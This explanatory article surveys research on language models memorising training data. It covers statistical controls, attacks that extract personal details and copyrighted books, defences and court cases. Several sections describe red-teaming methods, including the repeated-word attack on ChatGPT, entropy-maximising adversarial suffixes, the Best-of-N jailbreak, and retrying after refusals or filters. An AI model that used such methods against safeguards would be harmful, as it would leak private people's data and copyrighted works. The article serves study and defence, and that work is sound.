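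The models rarely reproduced passages that occurred only a few times in the training data, but the 2.7-billion-parameter model reproduced 53.6% of those that occurred about 100 times when it had 150 tokens of context. For the largest model, increasing the context from 50 tokens to 450 raised the overall share of passages it reproduced from 33% to 65%, or about ten points per doubling. A longer context reveals more of what the weights already contain, but an attacker who must supply 450 tokens to get the next 50 already has most of the passage.

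Carlini and colleagues tested whether larger models were simply better at guessing by giving the same passages to GPT-2, which had a different training set. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences, repeated tokens and common phrases. A GPT-Neo model of similar size completed 40%, and larger versions of GPT-2 did no better than smaller ones.

The percentages apply to a sample with far more repeated text than the Pile. In a random sample, the largest GPT-Neo model completed 7% of passages when given 950 tokens of context, compared with 4% for the smallest and 2% for GPT-2. Each tenfold increase in model size raised the completion rate by roughly two percentage points, a much smaller absolute effect than in the sample with more repetition. Carlini and colleagues estimate that at least 1% of the Pile is extractable from the largest model but not from GPT-2.

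#### How far the relations carry over

These relations cannot be used to predict one model family's memorisation from another's. The open model OPT, with 66 billion parameters, reproduced a smaller share of the Pile than the smallest GPT-Neo. OPT's developers had removed duplicates from its training data and also changed the sources, so either difference could be responsible.

Researchers compared models trained on the same web collection with and without duplicates. Removing repeated 50-token strings reduced extraction from 3.6% to 1.2% for passages that had originally occurred fewer than 35 times. It didn't help for passages with more than about 100 copies, probably because the procedure missed many near-duplicates.

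The training objective may also matter. Google's T5 models learn to fill in missing tokens rather than continue a text. A T5 model with 3 billion parameters memorised 3.5% of passages that appeared 100 times in its training data, far less than the similarly sized GPT-Neo, although the different objective also required a different test. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Yu and colleagues, 2026) found that diffusion models, which fill in a masked text over several steps, leaked much less memorised personal information than ordinary language models.

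### Books in open-weight models

The average rate of memorisation across a training set is a poor guide to how much of any particular work a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) examined 200 books and 14 models in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*. All the books came from Books3, a pirated collection of nearly 200,000 books that several developers are known to have used for training.

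The team moved through each book ten characters at a time. At every position, they took 100 tokens, gave the model the first 50 and calculated the probability that it would write the next 50 exactly. They counted a passage as extracted if this probability was at least 0.1%. A book's coverage is the share of its characters that lie in at least one extracted passage.

The table shows coverage for two books at stricter thresholds. All three models had Books3 in their training data.

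| Model | *Harry Potter*: at least 1% | *Harry Potter*: at least 50% | *Sandman Slim*: at least 1% | *Sandman Slim*: at least 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.9% | 43.3% | 0.38% | 0.12% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.5% | 4.4% | 0.27% | 0.10% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.08% | 0.34% | 0.26% |

At the 0.1% threshold, coverage of the first *Harry Potter* book in Llama 3.1 70B was about 96%, and the model had also memorised practically all of Orwell's *1984*. Yet only about 0.6% of a random sample of passages from Books3 were extractable from the same model. A model that had memorised one book in 200 completely and nothing else would have a similar average, so a model with a low average may still have memorised an entire book.

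The results for *Harry Potter* do not generalise to other books. Most of the 200 books had less than 2% coverage in Llama 3.1 70B, and results differed even between books by the same author and between models of similar size. Coverage of *The Alchemist* was about 49% in Llama 3.1 70B but 6% in Qwen 2.5 72B and 4% in DeepSeek V1 67B. The share of highly memorised books in the study is also not a reliable estimate for Books3, because the team picked half of the 200 by hand, including popular titles that they expected models to have memorised.

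Models probably memorise more of popular books because quotations and extra copies appear all over the internet, which would fit Carlini and colleagues' results on repetition. Popularity doesn't explain the differences between models, or why newer Llama models typically memorised more than older ones of the same size. Those differences presumably come from training choices, which the companies have not fully disclosed.

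A book may be stored in the weights even if its coverage in this test is low. For Toni Morrison's *Beloved*, coverage in Llama 3.1 70B rose from about 12.5% to nearly 80% when the team supplied 800 tokens of preceding text instead of 50. Even a book with high coverage can be hard for a user to obtain, because the test supplies genuine text before every passage. Llama 3.1 70B could write out nearly all of the first *Harry Potter* book from its opening words, but the team calls this an extreme case.

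### Controls against false claims of extraction

Short matches between a model's output and its training data often happen by chance. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (Cooper, 2026) gives the accepted minimum length as 50 tokens, or about 37 English words. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) asked OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public training data, to complete Wikipedia passages with the next 10 tokens. It produced the exact tokens for 7.54% of passages from its training data, but also for 1.84% of similar passages it had never seen. About a quarter of the apparent extractions were therefore probably good guesses.

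The same paper turns this comparison into a statistical test. The researcher collects *N* control passages that resemble the suspected training text but cannot have been in the training data, for instance because they are too recent. Each passage gets a score, such as its probability under the model. For a suspected passage *s*,

$$\hat p(s)=\frac{1+\text{number of controls that score at least as high as }s}{N+1}$$

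If none of 99 controls scores as high as *s*, this value is 0.01. Claiming memorisation only when the value is 0.01 or less limits false claims to 1% of passages that the model has not seen. Someone who tested 10,000 such passages would still expect about 100 false claims. The controls also have to be comparable to the passage being tested, which is hard to guarantee because recent text can differ from older text in subject and style.

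Long passages can pass such a test even when the model is very unlikely to generate them. For 50-token passages from books, the probability thresholds for Llama 3.1 70B were between $10^{-27}$ and $10^{-21}$. A passage with a probability of $10^{-21}$ may be memorised, but it would take more than two billion trillion samples to have a 90% chance of seeing it. The paper therefore uses "extractable memorisation" only for passages that pass the test and that the model is almost certain to produce within a realistic number of attempts.

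#### Common phrases and other sources

A model can memorise a passage in a book without having been trained on that book. In the 2025 book study, Cooper and colleagues tested Microsoft's Phi 4 on Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*. Phi 4's training data contained no complete copyrighted books, but the model reproduced text from four small areas of the book, including verses from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. It had probably memorised these from websites, so they are evidence of memorisation but not of training on Coates's book.

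The team also tested Llama models on four books published after the models were trained. In the example described in detail, only the copyright notice and popular quotations counted as extracted. Of about 62,000 other passages, the most probable had roughly a one in 10 quadrillion chance of being generated. The 0.1% threshold was therefore far higher than needed to exclude ordinary prose, but it couldn't exclude boilerplate and famous lines.

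#### Text that the model can copy

A chatbot told to repeat a sentence will usually repeat it, whether or not the sentence was in its training data. Less obvious prompts can have the same effect. One earlier method searches for a prompt that makes a model produce a chosen text, and counts the text as memorised if the prompt is shorter than the text. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* reports that this worked on Llama 2 13B for both a famous quotation from the ice hockey player Wayne Gretzky and something the basketball player Jalen Brunson said in 2026, years after the model's training. Since the search could find a prompt that steered the model to a sentence it had not been trained on, its success was not evidence of memorisation.

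Web search creates the same problem. A chatbot that finds a novel online and quotes a page from it has copied text from its context, even if the user never sees the source. A researcher should turn search off, or use a version of the model without it, and make sure that no uploaded file contains the passage. If that isn't possible, recent text can serve as a control. A chatbot that reproduces last week's article as accurately as an old one is probably copying both from its context.

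A dispute over the 2026 paper *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* shows how much these controls can matter. The paper reported that fine-tuned commercial models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book that was not in the fine-tuning data. Its method gave the model a detailed plot summary of each excerpt and collected 100 replies per excerpt. It then counted every run of at least five words that matched any part of the book. A book with 300 excerpts would produce 30,000 replies, or about 100 times as much text as the book.

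Cooper, who led the 2025 book study and uses a different measure, argues that five words are far too few and that the summaries could have revealed some of the wording. The paper did discard five-word phrases that appeared in the prompt, but shorter hints could remain. Cooper accepts that the longest matches, which run to hundreds of words, are genuine extraction. He doesn't show how much of the 85–90% is false, and says the paper lacks the control experiments needed to measure this. Running the same procedure on a comparable book published after the models' training would give an estimate of it.

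## Getting models to reproduce training data

Most tests of memorisation start with a passage from the training data and check whether the model can finish it. An attacker usually has no copy of the data, so they have to make the model write memorised text without knowing what it memorised, and then recognise that text in the model's output.

### Generate, rank and verify

Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2020), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, got the largest version of GPT-2, which has 1.5 billion parameters, to reproduce training data. They first generated 600,000 texts of 256 tokens each, in three equal batches. In one batch, the model started without a prompt. In another, the temperature started high to vary the openings, then fell so that the model could continue a memorised passage once it had begun one. In the third, each text started with 5 to 10 tokens from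 a web page.

The team then ranked the texts using membership inference, which means estimating whether a text was in the training data. Low perplexity is one sign, because training makes memorised text easy to predict. But after writing "I love you" ten times, a model also gives a high probability to an eleventh. The team therefore compared GPT-2's perplexity with a second measure of predictability, such as the perplexity under a smaller model or the size of the text after compression with the program zlib:

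$$\text{score}(x)=\frac{\log\text{PPL}(x)}{\text{zlib}(x)}$$

Repetitive text compresses to a very small size, so its score is not very low. A web address that contains a string of random characters hardly compresses. If GPT-2 still predicts the address easily, the score is very low, and the model has probably memorised it.

The team ranked each of the three batches by six methods, which gave 18 lists. They picked 100 high-ranking texts from each list, searched the web for matching passages and asked OpenAI to check the results against GPT-2's training data. Of the 1,800 candidates, 604 contained memorised text. The ranking method made a large difference. Among texts generated without a prompt, 9 of the 100 chosen by perplexity alone were memorised, compared with 59 of the 100 chosen by the zlib score.

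Much of the memorised text was harmless, such as news headlines, error logs and software licences. But 46 examples named individuals who were not in the news, and 32 contained contact details, half for private individuals and half for businesses. One example included a person's name, postal address, email address, phone number and fax number. Some of the memorised text appeared in only one training document, although GPT-2 was trained on each document about 12 times.

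### Automatic checking

In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) estimated that the GPT-2 attack recovered about 0.00001% of the training data. To find out whether the attack was weak or checking by hand had missed most of its successes, they kept the basic method of prompting models with five-token snippets of Wikipedia but automated the check.

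The team counted any run of at least 50 tokens as a success if it also appeared word for word in the training data. They chose this length by looking at news articles written after the data had been collected. Apart from direct quotations, these articles never shared a run of more than 25 tokens with the data, and the team doubled that number to be safe. When developers had not published their training data, the team searched nine terabytes of web text instead. This undercounts memorisation, because the model may have memorised pages missing from that text.

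In one billion tokens of output, GPT-2 produced about 166,000 different 50-token sequences found in the web text. These sequences can overlap, and a single 256-token text can contain up to 207 of them, so this count is not directly comparable with the earlier 604. Even so, the original attack had clearly extracted much more training data than the hand count showed. LLaMA 65B and RedPajama 7B each produced about 2.9 million such sequences.

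The team also compared this attack with the standard test, which prompts the model with the training text that precedes each passage. GPT-Neo 6B completed 5,010 passages in the standard test. The attack, which used no training data, recovered 1,799 of them (36%) after the model had generated several hundred billion tokens. It also recovered 618 passages that the standard test missed, probably because that test used greedy decoding.

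### ChatGPT and the repetition task

Prompting with random snippets for the model to continue barely worked on ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5 Turbo. A chat model answers the user's message rather than continuing it, and its developer may have trained it not to recite training data. When Nasr and colleagues tried this attack, only 0.02% of ChatGPT's output tokens belonged to memorised sequences, compared with 0.85% for GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, a related model that OpenAI had not tuned for chat.

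The team then asked ChatGPT to repeat a single word indefinitely. It repeated the word several hundred times and then drifted into other text. Most of this text was nonsense, but some of it came word for word from the training data. Roughly 3% of the output was memorised, about 150 times the share with the random snippets. The team's explanation is that the task made the model stop behaving like a chatbot and go back to continuing text as it had in pretraining.

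The team extracted more than 10,000 different memorised passages for $200. The longest was more than 4,000 characters long. The passages included website code, whole poems, paragraphs from novels, a Bitcoin address and personal details of dozens of people.

The team reported the attack to OpenAI on 30 August 2023 and published it about 90 days later. It did not work on any other commercial model they tried. *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) describes the attack as having worked on earlier versions of ChatGPT.

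#### Estimating what remained

An attack's yield depends on how long the attacker keeps going, so a small yield doesn't mean that the model has memorised little. Ecologists face a similar problem when they count fish. They catch, mark and release *N* fish, later catch *K* fish, and count the *L* that are already marked. The estimated population is *NK*/*L*. If they mark 100 fish and 10 of the 100 they catch later are marked, the lake should hold about 1,000.

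This assumes that every fish is equally easy to catch. Memorised passages are not, because a model produces some far more often than others. The same easy passages keep turning up, so the method greatly underestimates the total. Nasr and colleagues used the Good–Turing method instead, which makes no such assumption. In its simplest form, it estimates the chance that the next catch will be something new from the number of items seen exactly once, $n_1$, and the total number of catches, *n*:

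$$P(\text{new})\approx\frac{n_1}{n}$$

More than 93% of the passages extracted from ChatGPT appeared only once and about 4% appeared twice. If the remaining 3% appeared about four times each, $n_1/n$ is roughly 0.93/1.13, or 82%. Around four in five of the next memorised passages would then have been new, which suggests that $200 of queries extracted only a small part of what the attack could reach. The team estimated that more queries could extract over ten times as much.

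### Inducing uncertainty directly

The repetition task is unreliable on other models. Ko, Billa and colleagues (2025), in *Retracing the Past*, gave Llama 2 70B 500 repetition prompts. The model stopped repeating in 78% of cases, but most of what followed was meaningless. To find out what distinguished the rare cases in which it recited training data, they measured the entropy of its predictions. If $p_{t,u}$ is the probability of token *u* at position *t*, the entropy is

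$$H_t=-\sum_u p_{t,u}\log p_{t,u}$$

Entropy is low when the model puts most of its probability on one token and high when it spreads its probability over many. Ko and colleagues found that entropy rose and stayed high before the model produced memorised text, while other kinds of output usually lacked such a long, high peak. They then used GCG, the gradient search for adversarial suffixes, to find short strings that maximised the average entropy.

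The researchers first fine-tuned chat models on questions paired with answers to different questions. This weakened the models' chatbot training and was also meant to confuse them. The table gives the share of 500 prompts that led to a match of at least 50 tokens with text in open training sets. A near match allows up to ten wrong tokens out of 50.

| Attack | Llama 2 70B (base): exact | Llama 3 70B Instruct: exact | Llama 3 70B Instruct: near |
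|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Snippets of Wikipedia | 8.6% | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Random tokens | 10.8% | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| High-entropy strings | 22.2% | 6.0% (after fine-tuning) | 18.8% (after fine-tuning) |

The 18.8% is the share of prompts that produced some near-exact training text, not the share of the training data recovered. The attack required access to the model's weights, both for the search and for the fine-tuning, and its prompts bypassed the usual chat format, so an ordinary chatbot user could not carry it out.

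The high-entropy strings may also have contributed less than the fine-tuning. In a separate test on Llama 2 70B Chat without fine-tuning, the strings produced exact matches for 1.2% of prompts, no more than random tokens did. After fine-tuning, the rates were 3.0% for the strings and 2.4% for random tokens, a difference of three prompts out of 500. When the team allowed five wrong tokens, both scored 5.4%. On base models, however, strings found by the entropy search succeeded about twice as often as random tokens.

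### Books from commercial models

None of these attacks targets a particular text. Someone who wants a specific book can prompt the model with the book's opening. Ahmed and colleagues tried this on four commercial models between mid-August and mid-September 2025, using 13 books. Eleven were under copyright in the United States, and Llama 3.1 70B had heavily memorised most of the 13.

The first phase tests whether extraction looks feasible. The team gave the model the beginning of a short passage, usually from the book's first sentence or two, and asked it to continue. They compared the reply *R* with the genuine continuation *T* by finding the longest run of words that appears in both:

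$$s=\frac{\text{longest shared run of words}}{\text{number of words in }T}$$

The phase succeeded if *s* was at least 0.6. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 complied without a jailbreak. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4.1 did not, so the team used the Best-of-N jailbreak, trying up to 10,000 variants of the request.

In the second phase, the team supplied no more of the book and repeatedly asked the model to continue until it refused, signalled the end of the book or reached the request limit. This makes the result more relevant to what a user could obtain than the coverage figures for open-weight models, for which the researchers supplied genuine text before every passage.

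#### Near-verbatim recall

Over a whole book, a model will usually change a word here and there, so requiring an exact match would miss most of the copying. Counting every short match would have the opposite problem, because any two novels share many common phrases. Ahmed and colleagues therefore find the runs of words that the book and the output share, in the same order, and process them twice. First they join runs separated by no more than two words and discard anything shorter than 20 words. Then they join runs separated by up to ten words and discard anything shorter than 100. In both steps, the gaps also have to be of similar length in the two texts. If *m* is the number of matching words left and |*B*| the length of the book, then

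$$\text{near-verbatim recall}=\frac{m}{|B|}$$

Suppose a model reproduces 300 words of a 1,000-word story, gets five words wrong and continues correctly for another 200. Much later, it reproduces a further 60 words. The first two runs are joined and count as 500 matching words, while the 60-word run is too short to count, so the near-verbatim recall is 50%. The measure misses some genuine copying, including passages in the wrong order, but a chance match of 100 words is practically impossible.

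The table gives the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*. The cost covers only the second phase.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts | Near-verbatim recall | Longest copied run | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 words | $119.97 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | none | 76.8% | 9,070 words | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | none | 70.3% | 6,337 words | $8.16 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 words | $1.37 |

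This book was unusual, as most combinations of model and book yielded 10% or less of the text. For one romance novel, *The Duchess War*, extraction failed in the first phase on all four models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also produced more than 94% of Orwell's *1984* and of two books that are out of copyright, *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*. As a control, the team tried a novel published in July 2025, after the models' training, and extraction again failed in the first phase on every model.

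A low percentage can still be a lot of text. The 1.3% of *A Game of Thrones* that Grok 3 reproduced is about 3,700 words, and the 4.0% of *Harry Potter* that GPT-4.1 reproduced is about 3,200.

The table shows that each model had memorised at least the text it reproduced, but not which model had memorised the most. Ahmed and colleagues do not rank the models. They adjusted the settings separately for each model, partly to avoid triggering filters, and mostly reported the run that extracted the most text. Different settings gave very different results for Gemini on the same book. They also used a jailbreak on only two of the four models, and might have extracted a different amount from the other two if they had jailbroken them as well.

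### Image generators and diffusion language models

Image generators can also reproduce their training data. Wang and Asokan (2026), in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Language Models via Infilling*, cite researchers who had recovered individual training pictures from Stable Diffusion. Those researchers also hid part of a picture and had the model fill it in. The model reconstructed the hidden part more faithfully if the picture had been in its training data.

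Diffusion language models can fill gaps in text, so an attacker can supply words from both sides of a passage. Wang and Asokan tested two of them, LLaDA-8B and Dream-7B, after fine-tuning them on known data. They revealed half the tokens of each 100-token passage and had the model fill in the rest. The models reproduced up to three times as many passages verbatim when given the beginning and the end as when given only the first half.

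Earlier studies, such as that of Luo and colleagues, found that diffusion models leak less personal information than ordinary language models when given only the preceding text. Wang and Asokan got the same result with that method, but the difference shrank considerably when they also supplied the text that followed.

### How great is the risk to a person?

Copyright and privacy attacks differ in what the attacker knows and needs. Someone extracting a novel can name it, supply its first sentence and compare the output with a printed copy. Popular novels also appear many times in training data, which makes models more likely to memorise them. A private person's phone number may appear on only one page, which the attacker has never seen. However, a privacy attack can do harm by extracting just ten correct digits, far less text than a copyright attack needs.

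In the GPT-2 study, 16 of the 1,800 candidates (0.9%) contained contact details of private individuals. The candidates were chosen from 600,000 generated texts because they seemed most likely to be memorized, so the rate in ordinary output should be much lower. The rate also depends on the training data. A model trained on customer emails could leak far more private details than one trained on public web pages.

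Personal details that are already public can still cause harm in a new setting. The person whose details GPT-2 reproduced had posted them as the contact for a software project. A chatbot that gave the same number to a stranger asking about something else would be using it in a way the person never intended. Carlini and colleagues point out that this can happen with an honest user too, because a model can produce memorised text without being attacked.

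#### Targeting one person

Neither the GPT-2 attack nor the ChatGPT attack lets the attacker choose the victim. A stalker who wants one woman's address gains little from a method that produces random people's details. A targeted attack needs something that leads the model to reproduce her details.

In Al Sahili and colleagues' experiment, the attacker knows the 50 tokens that come before the missing text. For each of 1,000 passages from the training data, GPT-Neo 1.3B generated 20 possible continuations, and the attacker kept the one to which the model assigned the highest probability. With the best sampling settings, that continuation exactly matched the missing text for 50.7% of passages, although each passage had appeared only once in the training data. More elaborate tests of whether a continuation came from the training data hardly improved the choice.

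The 50.7% figure is probably far too high for ordinary passages. In the 2022 study of memorisation, GPT-Neo models rarely completed passages with so few copies in the training data, so this benchmark must contain passages that are unusually easy to extract. The attacker also needs the exact preceding text, which a person's name alone would not provide.

Courts and regulators sometimes release records with names and addresses blacked out, which gives an attacker the genuine text on both sides of each gap. Wang and Asokan fine-tuned models on 10,000 Enron emails and then hid only the personal details. The diffusion models recovered 2.5 to 4.5 times as many of these details when given the text on both sides as when given only the preceding text. With both sides, the diffusion model LLaDA recovered 40.5% of email addresses. Llama 2 7B, an ordinary language model, recovered 35.9% from the preceding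 text, and did better than LLaDA when the attacker also used the text after the gap to choose among several guesses.

These models were trained on the emails five times, so the rates don't apply to a web page that a large model was trained on once in pretraining. But they are relevant to a company or hospital that fine-tunes a model on its own records. The attacker also has to know which answers are right, because a model can produce a plausible address that belongs to nobody, or to someone else.

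### Defences

#### Removing duplicates

Removing repeated text before training should reduce memorisation, because models are more likely to memorise passages that appear often. In earlier experiments, it reduced memorisation threefold for passages with fewer than 35 copies. But OpenAI had already removed duplicate documents from GPT-2's training data, and the 2020 attack still succeeded.

Nasr and colleagues also tested Pythia, a family of open models with versions trained on data with and without duplicates. The table shows the number of different memorised 50-token sequences in one billion tokens of output.

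| Model | With duplicates | Duplicates removed |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 811,384 | 837,582 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 1,281,172 | 1,313,758 |

Removing duplicates did not reduce the total at all. The earlier result concerned particular passages that had lost their extra copies, so the two findings are compatible. A model might memorise those passages less and others more, particularly if its developer trains it for the same number of tokens on the smaller dataset, which repeats each remaining passage more often. Removing whole duplicate documents also leaves in passages that many different documents quote.

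#### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one training record can affect the finished model. The usual method caps the influence of each record on every update of the weights and adds random noise. In the simplest form of the guarantee, *A* is the training procedure, *D* and *D*′ are datasets that differ in one record, and *S* is any set of possible results:

$$\Pr[A(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[A(D')\in S]$$

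A smaller ε gives stronger protection. Suppose a model trained without a customer's record would produce her ten-digit phone number by chance once in 10 billion attempts. If ε is 3, adding her record can multiply this probability by at most $e^3\approx 20$, to about once in 500 million attempts, so an attacker would do almost as well by guessing.

The guarantee is weaker if the same information appears in several records. For ten records, the factor becomes $e^{30}$, or about 10 trillion, and the bound no longer rules anything out. Differential privacy therefore works better for medical files, with one file per patient, than for a copy of the web, where the same number or the same chapter of *Harry Potter* can appear on many pages.

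Differentially private training is the only one of these defences with a mathematical guarantee. Carlini and colleagues note that it takes longer than ordinary training and usually makes the model less accurate, partly because the model learns less from rare examples. The developers of GPT-2, GPT-3 and T5 did not use it.

#### Matching the output

A company can compare each reply with the model's training data and block long matches. Google has a safeguard of this general kind against reciting copyrighted text. In early tests by Ahmed and colleagues, it sometimes made Gemini return an empty reply, but they still extracted most of *Harry Potter*.

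Copied text can easily get past a filter that looks only for exact copies, even when no one is trying to evade it. Of Ko and colleagues' 500 prompts for Llama 3 70B Instruct, 94 led to a near match of 50 tokens and only 30 to an exact one. A filter for exact 50-token matches would have missed the other 64, or about two thirds of the near matches. Allowing for small differences catches more copying but makes the search slower and increases false alarms. Even exact matching takes a lot of storage, since Nasr and colleagues needed a 45-terabyte index to search nine terabytes of text.

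The filter also has to allow legitimate copying. A user may want the text of a software licence or a verse of the Bible, both of which appear in training data thousands of times. A 50-token threshold is far too high for personal data, because a phone number takes only a few tokens.

#### Refusal

Training a model to decline requests for copyrighted text takes few resources and stops casual users, but it leaves the memorised text in the weights, as the ChatGPT attack demonstrated in 2023. Similarly, GPT-4.1 refused to continue *Harry Potter* after the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues extracted more text by starting again at each chapter and retrying after refusals.

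In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (ICML 2026), Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3.1 to expand plot summaries into passages. The models then copied from books that were not in the fine-tuning data, sometimes for more than 460 words at a stretch. Models fine-tuned only on Haruki Murakami's novels copied from books by more than 30 other authors. The models could not have learned that text from Murakami's novels, so it must have been in their weights before fine-tuning.

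The memorisation researcher Cooper disputes the paper's figure of up to 85–90% of a book, because short matches and hints in the summaries could have inflated it. But when Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the models on synthetic text instead of real novels, extraction was close to zero. If the summaries and scoring were the same, hints and common phrases alone cannot explain a score of 85–90%, though they could still have raised it, since a model trained on real novels may write in a style that shares more short phrases with other novels.

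The dispute affects the size of the result more than its main implication. The longest runs, which Cooper does not dispute, are enough to show that refusal had hidden memorised text without removing it. A company that offers fine-tuning to its customers therefore can't rely on refusal training alone.

### The court cases

In the United States, the main question is whether training on copyrighted books counts as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. In two June 2025 rulings, *Bartz v. Anthropic* and *Kadrey v. Meta*, federal judges found that training a language model can be fair use, with limitations. As Ahmed and colleagues point out, both judges noted that the authors who sued had not shown that the models could reproduce substantial parts of their books. The rulings therefore leave open how a court would treat a model that can do so.

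A German court reached a different result in *GEMA v. OpenAI*, a case brought by the country's music rights society. It held that both the reproduced text and the memorised text inside the model can be infringing copies. The holding on memorised text matters more for developers, because a filter can stop the output but leaves the copy in the weights. OpenAI's appeal was still pending in January 2026.

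Liu and colleagues argue that their results undermine the American rulings, which they read as depending on adequate measures to prevent copying. The experiments alone can't establish this, because a court might treat text that appears after a simple request differently from text that takes thousands of jailbreak attempts or a specially fine-tuned model. The German case involved simple prompts, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 3 continued *Harry Potter* without a jailbreak. Extracting the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet took a jailbreak and about $120, far more than the price of a copy.

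Courts may also have to consider text that extraction measures don't count, because copyright can cover more than exact wording. When GPT-4.1 stopped reproducing *A Game of Thrones* word for word, it continued with the same characters and a similar scene in its own words. Its near-verbatim recall for that book was 0%.
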